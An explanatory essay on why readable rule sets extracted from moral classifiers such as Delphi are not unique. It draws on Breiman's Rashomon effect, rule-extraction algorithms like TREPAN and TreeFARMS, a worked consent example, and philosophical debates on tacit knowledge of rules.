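# The Rashomon Effect and the Non-Uniqueness of Rules Extracted from a Moral Classifier

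## Moral classifiers, rule extraction and the Rashomon effect

A moral classifier is a trained model that takes a described case and returns a moral verdict on it, or a choice between options. Its workings usually consist of numerical weights that nobody can read, so researchers approximate it with an extracted rule set, which is a short, readable set of rules, tree, list or formula built to reproduce the classifier's verdicts. They can usually build many rule sets for the same classifier, and these often reproduce its verdicts about equally well even though they cite different features and would treat some new cases differently. The statistician Leo Breiman described the general phenomenon in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. The effect is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that the rules extracted from a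 moral classifier are the code it follows.

### Two moral classifiers

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large moral classifier called Delphi. It is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, most of them from crowdworkers in the United States. On cases held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. Small changes of wording can reverse its verdict. Delphi returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues chose to train on examples partly because abstract rules conflict in ordinary life. For example, someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying to follow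 the rule against hurting loved ones. Because Delphi was not given a list of principles, if its verdicts follow one, it has to be extracted after training.

Much smaller networks can also classify moral cases. In a 2013 study, the philosopher Guarini trained a network with 24 hidden units (the units between input and output) on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. In each case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with various motives and consequences, and the network outputs "permissible" or "impermissible". Guarini trained it to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible.

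### How researchers extract rules

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first rule-extraction method to 1988 and describes a 1995 taxonomy that sorts methods partly by how much they use the network's internal structure. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit readable rules to its outputs. Decompositional methods extract a rule for each unit, then combine these into rules that relate inputs to outputs. Some hybrid methods examine the units but extract input-output rules directly. All of these methods produce rules such as "if x₁ and x₅ hold and x₂ does not, then class 1".

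Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, worked out a pedagogical method in detail. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree, in which the answer to each question determines the next question until a verdict comes out. TREPAN starts by labelling the training examples with the network's own verdicts in place of the correct answers. It then extends the tree at the node n with the highest value of

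reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

that is, the estimated share of cases that arrive at n, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. Deep in a tree few real cases remain, too few to pick a good question. TREPAN therefore generates artificial cases that satisfy all the answers on the path so far, and submits them to the network for a verdict. It draws the features' values one by one from their frequencies in the training data, so some artificial cases may combine features that never occur together in life. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial, before each choice of question, and capped the tree at 15 questions.

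*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes a decompositional algorithm by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules for each layer of a deep network and then merges them. *NN2Rules* (2022), also decompositional, uses only the network's parameters, without data, to produce a list of rules that agrees with the network on every case by construction.

Both routes need features that a person can read, but a classifier such as Delphi takes free text, so a person or another model must first describe each case in yes-or-no terms. For example, a prompt in *MoVa* (2025) has a language model mark which of ten moral rules each of two actions violates. The moral rules include "Do not kill", "Do not deceive" and "Do not break your promises". Marks like these could serve as inputs to a readable rule set. Ten marks can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case, and a rule set that uses only those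 marks must treat cases with the same marks alike.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Two percentages describe how good an extracted rule set is, and people easily confuse them. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model agrees with the human judgments. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an extracted rule set agrees with the classifier it came from. For N cases x₁ … x_N, with human judgments y, a classifier g and a rule set r:

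accuracy(r) = (number of cases with r(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

fidelity(r) = (number of cases with r(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)) / N

Craven and Shavlik measured both fidelity to the network and accuracy on four datasets. None of the datasets involved moral judgments, so accuracy here means agreement with the recorded correct answer rather than with a human judgment. On heart-disease records, the extracted tree agreed with its network in 94.1% of test cases but gave the right answer in only 81.8%, while the network was right in 84.5%. On promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the tree gave the right answer more often (87.6%) than it agreed with its network (85.7%).

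The promoter network erred on 9.4% of cases and the tree on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. Since the task has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. The tree must therefore have been right and the network wrong in (14.3 + 9.4 − 12.4) / 2 = 5.65% of cases, and the reverse in the other 8.65%. The 5.65% are an improvement if the goal is to detect promoters, but all 14.3% are errors if the tree is meant to describe the network.

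The right measure therefore depends on the claim. Accuracy shows how well the rules capture people's judgments, while fidelity shows how well they capture Delphi's, including its mistakes. A perfect copy would also reproduce Delphi's judgments in the 7.2% of held-out cases where it disagrees with the crowdworkers. *NN2Rules* recommends full fidelity for this reason, so that the rules can be used to investigate a network's errors. In its comparison, two pedagogical methods, TREPAN and an ordinary decision tree, fell further short of full fidelity on the cases the network had got wrong than on the test cases as a whole. An average fidelity of 95%, for example, can thus hide a concentration of disagreements in the cases where an explanation would be most useful.

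### Breiman's statement of the effect

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, took the name "Rashomon effect" from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four people see a violent incident from different vantage points and later report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. He wrote that in statistics, one class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error.

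Breiman's main illustration is a statistician who has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five. There are 30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506 ways to choose the five, which Breiman rounds to about 140,000. Statisticians commonly keep the equation with the lowest residual sum of squares, the total of the squared gaps between predicted and observed values. But Breiman observed that many other five-variable equations usually come within 1.0% of the lowest. He gave three examples, which use variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; variables 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and variables 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, and its weight is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. A statistician who used one of these equations to judge which variables matter would therefore reach a different conclusion from someone who used either of the others.

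Breiman gave those equations as hypothetical examples, without a dataset. For decision trees and neural networks, he drew on his own experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from random starting weights, and found 32 distinct minima, or points where no small change to the weights reduces the error. These had about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

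Breiman described all this in one paragraph, with too little detail for a reader to repeat it, but larger experiments have since supported his result. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes a study he did with 39 colleagues of image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language systems and models of clinical risk. They trained several copies of each model, which usually differed only in their random starting weights, and confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test data. The copies varied far more, sometimes by an order of magnitude, on what the team called stress tests, such as accuracy on pixelated images or the stability of a prediction when the gender of a pronoun changes. D'Amour adds that he noticed only after the project ended that Breiman's paper contained a small version of the same experiment.

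The collection of models that tie in this way is now known as the Rashomon set. To define one, an analyst picks a class of models F, such as all decision trees with at most four questions, and a measure of error L. If f* is the model in F with the least error, then

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The tolerance ε is how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as equally good. Breiman's 1.0% corresponds to ε = 0.01 × L(f*). For extracted rule sets, the natural measure of error is 1 − fidelity, and different rule sets in the same Rashomon set are rivals. The number of rivals a rule set has is defined only after the analyst has chosen both F and ε.

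Breiman used the effect as an argument against his own profession. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the standard checks, and report different mechanisms in nature. Rudin, whose group has built algorithms that list every good decision tree for a dataset, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that if many different models are good, some of them are probably simple enough to read. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a readable model to use, but it is a problem for someone who wants to recover the classifier's own moral code. A large Rashomon set makes it easy to find a short rule set with high fidelity, so finding one is weak evidence that it is the right one.

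### The consent example

A small invented classifier illustrates the problem. It classifies acts by three yes-or-no features: whether the act harms someone (H), whether the person affected has consented to it (C), and whether it involves deceiving anyone (D). An analyst proposes two rules based on the classifier's verdicts on 100 cases.

Rule A: an act is wrong if and only if there is no consent.

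Rule B: an act is wrong if and only if there is deception, or harm without consent.

| Features present | Cases | Classifier's verdict | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 40 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| H and D | 30 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| H only | 15 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| H and C | 10 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| D only | 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
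| none | 0 | unknown | wrong | permissible |
| C and D | 0 | unknown | permissible | wrong |
| H, C and D | 0 | unknown | permissible | wrong |

Both rules have a fidelity of 100 out of 100, so they are rivals even at a tolerance of zero. The 100 cases leave out three combinations, and the rules disagree on all of them. Each is therefore a separating case, a case on which rival rule sets give different verdicts.

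The two rules have little in common as moral outlooks. Rule A makes an act wrong whenever consent is missing, so even a solitary walk is wrong, though it harms and deceives nobody. Rule B allows the walk but makes it wrong to deceive someone who has agreed to the act, even if no harm follows. Most people would find Rule A absurd once they thought of the walk, but none of the 100 cases counts against it. In those cases, deception never occurs together with consent, and every act without consent involves harm or deception, so "no consent" and "deception, or harm without consent" pick out the same 50 acts.

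The classifier could give either verdict on each of the three missing combinations, so 2³ = 8 different functions match all 100 cases. Rules A and B are two of these, and they disagree on all three missing combinations.

### Nature and a network that takes questions

The analyst with the consent classifier is in one respect much better off than the statisticians Breiman had in mind, who had to take the cases that nature provided. Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns a case into an outcome, which the modeller imitates by building a second box. In one early project, he tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables recorded over seven years. He could not create an extra day with Monday's wind and Thursday's temperature to see what the ozone level would be. The outcomes were also noisy, by which Breiman meant that variables nobody had measured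 affected them.

Someone extracting rules from a network can obtain missing observations by submitting new cases to it. If its weights are fixed and there is no randomness in how it produces its answers, the network returns the same verdict on the same input every time. Craven and Shavlik therefore treat the network as an oracle. In the consent example, the analyst needs three queries. If the classifier returns "wrong" for consent with deception, Rule A is ruled out; if it returns "permissible", Rule B is. After all three answers, only one of the eight functions is left, and it may be neither A nor B.

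Rudin traces the Rashomon effect to noise. Noisy outcomes make complex models perform badly on new data, which pushes the modeller towards a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class are about equally good. She adds that the effect may not exist to the same extent where the input determines the answer. A network gives a fixed answer to each input, so on this account the effect should be less of a problem when extracting rules from one. D'Amour's experience suggests otherwise. As models of images and language became more accurate, there turned out to be more ways to predict well on a test set than anyone had expected.

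The consent example suggests how both can be right. Its 100 verdicts contain no noise, since the same features always get the same verdict, yet A and B still tie. Noise makes it hard to tell models apart on the available cases, whereas gaps in those cases mean that models may differ on untested ones. A query fills a gap only for the case someone thinks to ask about. An analyst can ask about all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, but thirty such features have 1,073,741,824 combinations, and no complete list exists for free text.

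The analyst's choice of features can also reintroduce noise. Suppose an analyst describes Delphi's cases with two features, "kills an animal" and "does it for a child". Killing a bear to save a child and killing a bear to please a child then have identical descriptions, yet Delphi classifies the first as acceptable and the second as wrong. No rule using only those two features can match both verdicts, so Delphi will look erratic to the analyst. This is noise in Breiman's sense, the effect of an unmeasured variable, but here the analyst left the variable out and can put it back.

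### Five sources of non-uniqueness

Queries, then, eliminate some rivals, and others survive because they have nothing to do with missing cases. Non-uniqueness enters at five points between the human judgments and the finished rules:

- Many networks from one dataset: the same judgments and different random starting weights can produce classifiers that differ on new cases, which is why El Mekkaoui and colleagues list consistency across training sessions among the measures of a rule set's quality.
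- Many approximations of one network: even with the classifier fixed, several short rule sets can each miss a different few percent of its verdicts and end up with the same fidelity.
- Many formulations of one function: Craven and Shavlik point out that "at least two of a, not-b and c" is logically equivalent to "a and not-b, or a and c, or not-b and c", although one is a count and the other a list of alternatives.
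- Many readings of one text: "Killing is wrong" can be an exceptionless rule or, as Guarini explains, a single consideration that self-defence may outweigh.
- Many algorithms matched to one set of internal states: an investigator who opens the network may find that more than one step-by-step procedure lines up with the same pattern of activity.

These ties matter to the dispute over whether ethics can be codified. The uncodifiability thesis, which is close to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's particularism, holds that no set of explicit rules can capture moral competence. A short rule set that reproduced a competent judge's verdicts would look like a counterexample. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides generally require a moral principle to explain the verdicts as well as be true of every case. A fidelity score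 cannot show that any one rule set explains the verdicts while rivals that cite different features score just as well.

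## Stating what an extracted rule set is claimed to be

Someone who reports having found a network's moral rules may be making any of four claims, and good evidence for one can be no evidence at all for another. Applied to Rule B of the consent example (deception, or harm without consent), the four claims are:

- Summary: Rule B matches the verdicts the classifier has already given on the 100 cases.
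- Prediction: Rule B will match the classifier's verdicts on cases that nobody has yet submitted.
- Use: the classifier arrives at its verdicts by means of Rule B.
- Correctness: acts really are wrong when, and only when, Rule B makes them so.

An analyst can show that a rule summarizes the classifier just by counting how often their verdicts match, and Rule B passes this test. It is still a summary even though Rule A scores equally well, but it is not the only one.

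A claim that a rule set predicts the classifier's verdicts has to be tested on cases that were not used to choose the rules. If these cases come from the same source as the first hundred, they may again include no deception with consent, in which case Rules A and B will tie again. The analyst therefore has to say which cases the prediction covers. Wherever rival rules disagree about a case, the claim is at risk, because the classifier can return only one verdict and at least one of the rules must get it wrong.

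The claim of use is a claim about what causes the classifier's verdicts. Two rule sets can agree on every possible case and still describe different ways of reaching the verdict, so a rival rule set threatens this claim even when no query could distinguish the two. Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, makes a similar distinction in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain AI systems' outputs. Many of the field's methods offer only a statistical argument that their explanations are valid. Lam holds that every explanation expresses a rule, and that an analyst can attribute the rule to the system by locating it in the system's internal parts.

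Showing that an extracted rule is morally correct requires a moral argument. Delphi's high agreement with crowdworkers does not establish that its verdicts are right, because crowdworkers can be mistaken, and a rule's fidelity to Delphi does even less to establish that the rule is right. The solitary walk would be just as good an objection to Rule A if nobody had ever built a classifier. Rules that disagree cannot both be correct, however well they fit Delphi, so rival rules matter here mainly to someone who hoped to infer correctness from fit.

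Talking about a classifier's reasons makes it easy to move from claiming that the classifier uses a rule to claiming that the rule is correct. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* discusses one view on which a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. The article concludes that black-box models do not meet this condition, and that the output of explainability methods is better understood as causal explanation. "It returned 'wrong' because of the deception" may therefore be a true statement about causes without giving a reason the classifier had, let alone a good one.

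The claim of use is the hardest of the four to make precise. Philosophers of language faced the same difficulty with the rules of grammar, which people follow fluently without being able to state.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970, reprinted 1972), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one that draws on the Latin grammarians and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. They are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they define the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys' speech, because both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Guiding is causal, and in Quine's strict usage a rule guides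 only someone who knows it and can state it. Native English speakers' speech also fits both grammars, as a stone's motion fits the law of falling bodies, but neither grammar guides them.

By this standard, no rules guide a network like Guarini's, because it cannot state any. The claim that the network uses the extracted rules needs a weaker standard, and Quine found one in the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers. They held that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind, even if they cannot state it, so one of two extensionally equivalent grammars may be right and the other wrong.

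Quine allowed that this might be true but doubted that anyone had said what would count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. The sentence is well formed under both, so a speaker's acceptance of it favours neither. Quine argued that asking speakers which parts are the real ones doesn't help either, because linguists have no test for what "real" means here and would be asking a question they do not understand themselves. Asking a language model which moral rules it uses raises much the same difficulty. The model will produce an answer, but the analyst still needs to find out whether that answer describes the cause of the model's verdicts.

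For Quine, simplicity does not settle which grammar speakers have in mind. If every alternative to a grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could go on choosing the simplest one that marks out the right sentences, and a claim about what speakers have in mind would add nothing. That claim has content only if there are several manageable grammars that differ appreciably. An analyst with a Rashomon set full of short rule sets is in the same position.

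Quine allowed that speakers have dispositions besides accepting and rejecting sentences, such as a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others, and that these might favour one grammar. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but argues against it. Whoever is right about grammar, the same demand applies to networks. An analyst who claims that a network uses one rule set and not an equivalent one has to name some observable difference that this makes.

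### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a difference in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). His example, as Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets it out, is a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. Two theories describe what they mean:

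- T1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One of them might be that Fa is true if and only if John is bald.
- T2 has 21 axioms. Ten give what each name stands for, ten give what each predicate is true of, and the last makes a sentence true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate.

T1 and T2 give every sentence the same meaning, so a competent speaker's understanding fits both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes the resulting dispute as being about whether speakers know only a theory's theorems or also its axioms. In a moral classifier, the verdicts correspond to the theorems and the extracted rules to the axioms.

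Evans took tacit knowledge of an axiom to be a disposition, and a disposition to be a real underlying state of the speaker that causes the behaviour. A speaker tacitly knows that a stands for John if the speaker is in a state that, together with tacit knowledge of any predicate, produces the right judgment about the sentence joining that predicate to a. On this account, T1 attributes 100 separate states to the speaker, and T2 attributes 20. Each of T2's states helps cause the reactions to ten sentences, and two of them help cause the reaction to any one sentence.

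Patterns of learning and loss can therefore distinguish the theories. If T2 is right, a learner who has met a in some sentences and F in others should understand Fa on first hearing it, whereas T1 gives no reason to expect this. An injury that destroys the speaker's grasp of a should remove all ten sentences that contain it, and one that destroys both a and F should remove 19. An injury that removed Fa but none of the other 99 sentences would favour T1. Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's nervous system would be decisive. Wright thinks this reverses the order of evidence, because the patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the nervous system to accept.

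None of this requires the speaker to believe T2. Evans contrasted beliefs with the state of a rat that avoids a food that made it sick. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, keep it away from their family, or take small daily doses to build up resistance, depending on what they want, whereas the rat can only avoid the food. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is like the rat's state because it only contributes to understanding sentences. A classifier could likewise use Rule B without believing that deception is wrong.

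One of Wright's objections is that Evans counts 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. The dispositions Evans describes for names and predicates already lead speakers to combine them correctly, so no state is left to correspond to the rule of combination, yet T2 would not work without that rule. Another objection is that Evans defines tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright grants that understanding a name and understanding a predicate depend on each other in this way, but he expects a non-circular description of what a disposition does and under what conditions.

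The most important objection for moral classifiers is that the evidence seems to support T1 just as well if one adds a note about causes. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and record that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains the term a. Similarly, an analyst could keep a plain table of a classifier's verdicts and mark which of them share a component. The evidence is still useful, because the marked table already contains most of what the claim of use was supposed to add. But the objection limits what the evidence can support. Damage might show that one component affects every verdict on acts without consent, but that component might still be responding to certain words rather than to consent.

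### Davies on common causes

Martin Davies developed Evans's suggestion into a general condition. In a 1990 version, a process is causally systematic relative to a pattern if one mechanism operates as "a causal common factor" for all the steps from input to output that share the pattern. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this condition to language models and illustrates it with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have one process for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence separately, and its outputs would be the same either way. Changing the shared process should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised pair should change only one answer.

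Davies's earlier paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?* (1987), adds another kind of evidence, the revision of an axiom. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains the role of this evidence with a third theory, T3, which builds the rule of combination into each of the ten predicate axioms instead of stating it separately. T3 has 20 axioms to T2's 21, which is presumably the five per cent in Davies's title. Losing a name or a predicate removes the same ten sentences under either theory. But if the speaker began to combine names with predicates in a new way, T2 would need one revision, affecting all 100 sentences, while T3 would need ten revisions, each affecting ten sentences.

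Evidence from revision also helps where evidence from loss is misleading. Davies imagined a speaker who has T1 in the head and stores the 100 resulting meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient supply the grid, so when a supply fails, the speaker loses all the sentences with one name or all those with one predicate. T2 predicts this pattern, but the meanings in a row share only a nutrient supply, and the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. If the name a came to stand for someone else, this speaker would have to change ten cells one at a time, whereas a speaker who used T2 could change all ten meanings by revising a single axiom.

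*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that revision has the same weakness as loss. Revision connects causes with information more tightly, but Davies has not fully explained what makes a process informational rather than merely causal, so revision may have its own version of the nutrient story. For example, some mechanism might copy any change in one cell along its row, whatever the cells contained. The objection is right that no pattern of loss and revision proves that a rule is at work, but the patterns are still evidence, because the alternative explanation becomes more contrived with each additional pattern it has to reproduce.

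### Damage and retraining in the consent example

Querying the consent classifier is a much easier way to eliminate Rule A or Rule B than damaging it, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the remaining rule. Budding makes this point about a classifier of cats and dogs whose outputs fit one rule about ears and another about pupils. Testing the classifier on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits, but that rule would still only describe the network's behaviour. Even if Rule B fit the classifier's answer to every query, a plain list of eight verdicts, one for each combination of harm, consent and deception, would fit equally well, because it agrees with Rule B in every case, as T1 agrees with T2.

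Damage can provide evidence of a different kind. If the network uses Rule A, some part of it should register consent, and every verdict should depend on that part. If it uses Rule B, there should be parts that register harm, consent and deception. Suppose an experimenter can fix any such part so that it gives the same reading in every case. The number of verdicts that should change, out of the original 100, depends on the rule:

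| Damage | Changes if the network uses Rule A | Changes if it uses Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Consent always registers as absent | 50 | 10 |
| Consent always registers as present | 50 | 15 |
| Deception always registers as absent | 0 | 5 |
| Harm always registers as absent | 0 | 15 |

When consent always registers as absent, Rule A makes every act wrong and reverses all 50 "permissible" verdicts. Rule B reverses only the ten for harm with consent, because the other 40 acts involve neither harm nor deception. When deception always registers as absent, Rule B reverses the five verdicts on deception alone, but the 30 acts that combine harm with deception stay wrong because they are also harmful without consent. The experimenter needs no new kinds of case to tell the rules apart, since they agree on all 100 cases while the network is intact but give different verdicts on some of those cases once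 it is damaged.

A network that had memorised one verdict for each combination of features could still be mistaken for one that used Rule B. Deleting its entry for deception alone would change five verdicts, and deleting its entry for harm alone would change 15, the same numbers as in the table. Making both changes at once would distinguish the two networks. Under Rule B, fixing both harm and deception as absent should change 50 verdicts, because the 30 acts that combine them would also no longer be classified as wrong. Deleting the two memorised entries should change only 5 + 15 = 20.

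Retraining corresponds to revision. Suppose someone retrains the network to return "permissible" for two of the five acts that involve only deception, then checks the other 98 cases. If the network used Rule A and the retraining reversed its response to missing consent, the other 48 "wrong" verdicts should change too. If it used Rule B and the retraining removed the part about deception, the verdicts on the other three acts of deception should change, but those on the 45 acts of harm without consent should not. If it had memorised all 100 cases individually, no other verdicts should change.

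Retraining need not revise a rule so cleanly. It adjusts a network's weights until the errors on the new examples shrink, and adding an exception is one way to shrink them. A network that used Rule A might end up with "wrong without consent, unless there is deception and no harm". Exactly three further verdicts would then change, as they would if the network had used Rule B from the start. The verdict on the solitary walk would still distinguish the two cases, because Rule A with this exception makes the walk wrong, while Rule B without its part about deception permits it.

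All these predictions assume that some part of the network registers consent. Davies doubted that networks met this kind of condition. He required inputs of the same type to share some property that sends them through the same process, but a network's pattern of activity for "coffee" probably differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". A signed form and a nod might differ in the same way, even though both express consent. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models represent inputs with similar meanings by similar patterns, and this may be enough to send those inputs through the same process.

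Budding considers the evidence that language models have such common causes compelling but preliminary, and two of the reasons for caution apply to the consent example. The same units often take part in several processes, so damage aimed at consent could also change verdicts that do not depend on consent. Different layers can also perform similar functions, so a network might use Rule A and still return the same verdicts after the damage, because a second part also detects consent. Researchers who intervene on real networks have to allow for both possibilities before they treat the changed verdicts as evidence for or against a rule.

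## Finding the rule sets that fit equally well

Most extraction algorithms return a single rule set, so the analyst does not learn how many others would have fitted as well. Since 2022, computer scientists have published algorithms that list all the good decision trees for a dataset. They designed these algorithms for recorded outcomes such as repeat offences, but the algorithms work the same way on a network's verdicts. The analyst first has to define exactly which trees count as good.

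### A definition with a price on length

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, score each tree t by adding a penalty for size to its error:

Obj(t) = (share of cases t gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves in t)

A leaf is an end point of the tree, where a verdict comes out, and λ is the price of one leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. If t* is the tree with the lowest score, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the chosen class with

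Obj(t) ≤ Obj(t*) + ε.

When the trees are meant to describe a network, the share of cases a tree gets wrong becomes the share on which it disagrees with the network:

1 − fidelity(t) + λ × leaves(t) ≤ 1 − fidelity(t*) + λ × leaves(t*) + ε

The human judgments the network learned from appear nowhere in this formula.

Xin and colleagues state the tolerance as a proportion, so a tree qualifies if Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*). The tolerance therefore shrinks as the best tree improves, which can exclude rivals when the fit is perfect. In the consent example, Rule A (wrong without consent) is a tree with one question and two leaves. It makes no errors, so it scores 0.02 at λ = 0.01. Rule B (wrong with deception, or with harm and no consent) needs four leaves and scores 0.04. With a tolerance of 10%, which Xin and colleagues use in most of their timing experiments, the threshold is 0.022. Rule A then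 has no rivals, even though Rule B also matches all 100 verdicts. A fixed tolerance of 0.02 would admit both.

### Counting rivals in the consent example

Without a penalty on length, we can count every rival by hand. A verdict function assigns "wrong" or "permissible" to each of the eight combinations of features, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. The five combinations in the sample have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 cases, and a function that gets a combination wrong misclassifies all of that combination's cases. Verdicts on the three missing combinations don't affect the fit, so they always multiply the count by eight.

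| Verdicts matched | What the function may get wrong | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | nothing | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| At least 95 | nothing, or deception alone (5 cases) | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| At least 90 | nothing, or deception alone, or harm with consent (10 cases) | 3 × 8 = 24 |

A function cannot get both deception alone and harm with consent wrong and still match 90 verdicts, because it would lose 15.

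The counts depend on the choice of sample as well as the tolerance. If each of the five combinations had 20 cases, a function that got one combination wrong would match only 80 verdicts, and the count would stay at eight in all three rows of the table. The extra functions at 95 and 90 qualify only because deception alone and harm with consent are rare among the 100 cases.

The choice of features can eliminate every rival rule. Suppose the analyst records harm and consent but not deception. All four combinations of those two features occur in the sample, and the classifier gives the same verdict on every act with the same combination. Of the 16 possible functions of the two features, only Rule A matches all 100 verdicts. The analyst would have a unique rule with perfect fidelity, but only because the analyst did not record deception.

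Which rules fit equally well also depends on the kind of rule the analyst allows. If a rule can ask only one question, Rule A matches all 100 verdicts, while "wrong if and only if there is harm" and "wrong if and only if there is deception" match 85 each. Rule A is therefore the only one that qualifies until the tolerance reaches 15%. A rule's form also affects its penalty for length. "Wrong if at least two of the three features are present" is one short line when written as a count, but it has six leaves as a tree, so a penalty on leaves discourages rules that add up considerations.

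### How TreeFARMS lists every good tree

Counting by hand soon becomes impossible. A tree is either a single leaf or a question with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of trees with k features and at most d questions in a row is

A(d, k) = 1 + k × A(d − 1, k − 1)², with A(0, k) = 1.

This gives 244 trees for three features and three questions, and about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 features and four questions, before anyone has chosen the verdicts at the leaves. The algorithm of Xin and colleagues, TreeFARMS, avoids building most of them. It works in four steps:

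1. It finds the best tree with an existing algorithm and calculates the threshold, the worst score that still qualifies.
2. It grows partial trees from the first question down. For each, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could reach, by adding up the errors at finished leaves, the price of the leaves so far and any errors that no completion could avoid. If this total is over the threshold, it discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it.
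3. For each group of cases that a path of answers can lead to, it stores the surviving subtrees, filing those with equal scores together.
4. It pairs the subtrees on the two sides of each question and keeps the pairs whose scores add up to no more than the threshold.

The unavoidable errors in the second step come from pairs of cases with identical features but different verdicts. Every tree must get one case in each pair wrong. This happened with Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear, which two features were too few to separate.

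In the consent example, the search is short enough to follow. Let λ be 0.01 and the threshold 0.04, and suppose the search skips any question that has the same answer for all the remaining cases or leads to the same verdict for either answer. A tree with no questions would get 50 cases wrong and score 0.51, so the search has to start with one of the three features.

- Consent first: all the acts with consent are permissible and all the others are wrong. Two leaves are enough, and the tree scores 0.02. This is Rule A.
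- Deception first: all 35 deceptive acts are wrong, so they need one leaf, which leaves 0.03 for the other 65. Asking about consent next sorts them correctly for 0.02 and gives the tree "wrong with deception or without consent", with a score of 0.03. Asking about harm and then consent costs 0.03 and gives Rule B, with a score of 0.04.
- Harm first: among the 45 harmless acts, a single leaf would get the five deceptive ones wrong and cost 0.06. That is already over the threshold, so the search drops every tree with that leaf without examining the harmful acts. A question about either consent or deception sorts the harmless acts for 0.02. The harmful acts cost 0.02 with a question about consent, or 0.03 with one about deception and then one about consent. Only the 0.02 option fits, which gives two trees that score 0.04.

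Five trees qualify. Two of them start with harm, and one of those two tests consent on both branches, which makes it a longer version of Rule A. The five trees therefore express four different functions.

Grouping subtrees by score saves a lot of work in larger searches. In a ten-case example by Xin and colleagues, the left side of a question has five possible subtrees and the right side has three, which makes 15 pairs. But the left subtrees have only three different scores and the right subtrees two, so the algorithm checks just six sums. One sum is over the threshold, which rules out one pair, and the algorithm keeps the other 14 trees.

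The sets can be enormous. The numbers of trees in this table come from multiplying the run times that Xin and colleagues report by the number of trees found per second:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Run time | Trees in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive Restaurant (use of coupons) | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | about 440 million |
| Monk2 (an artificial puzzle) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | about 106 million |
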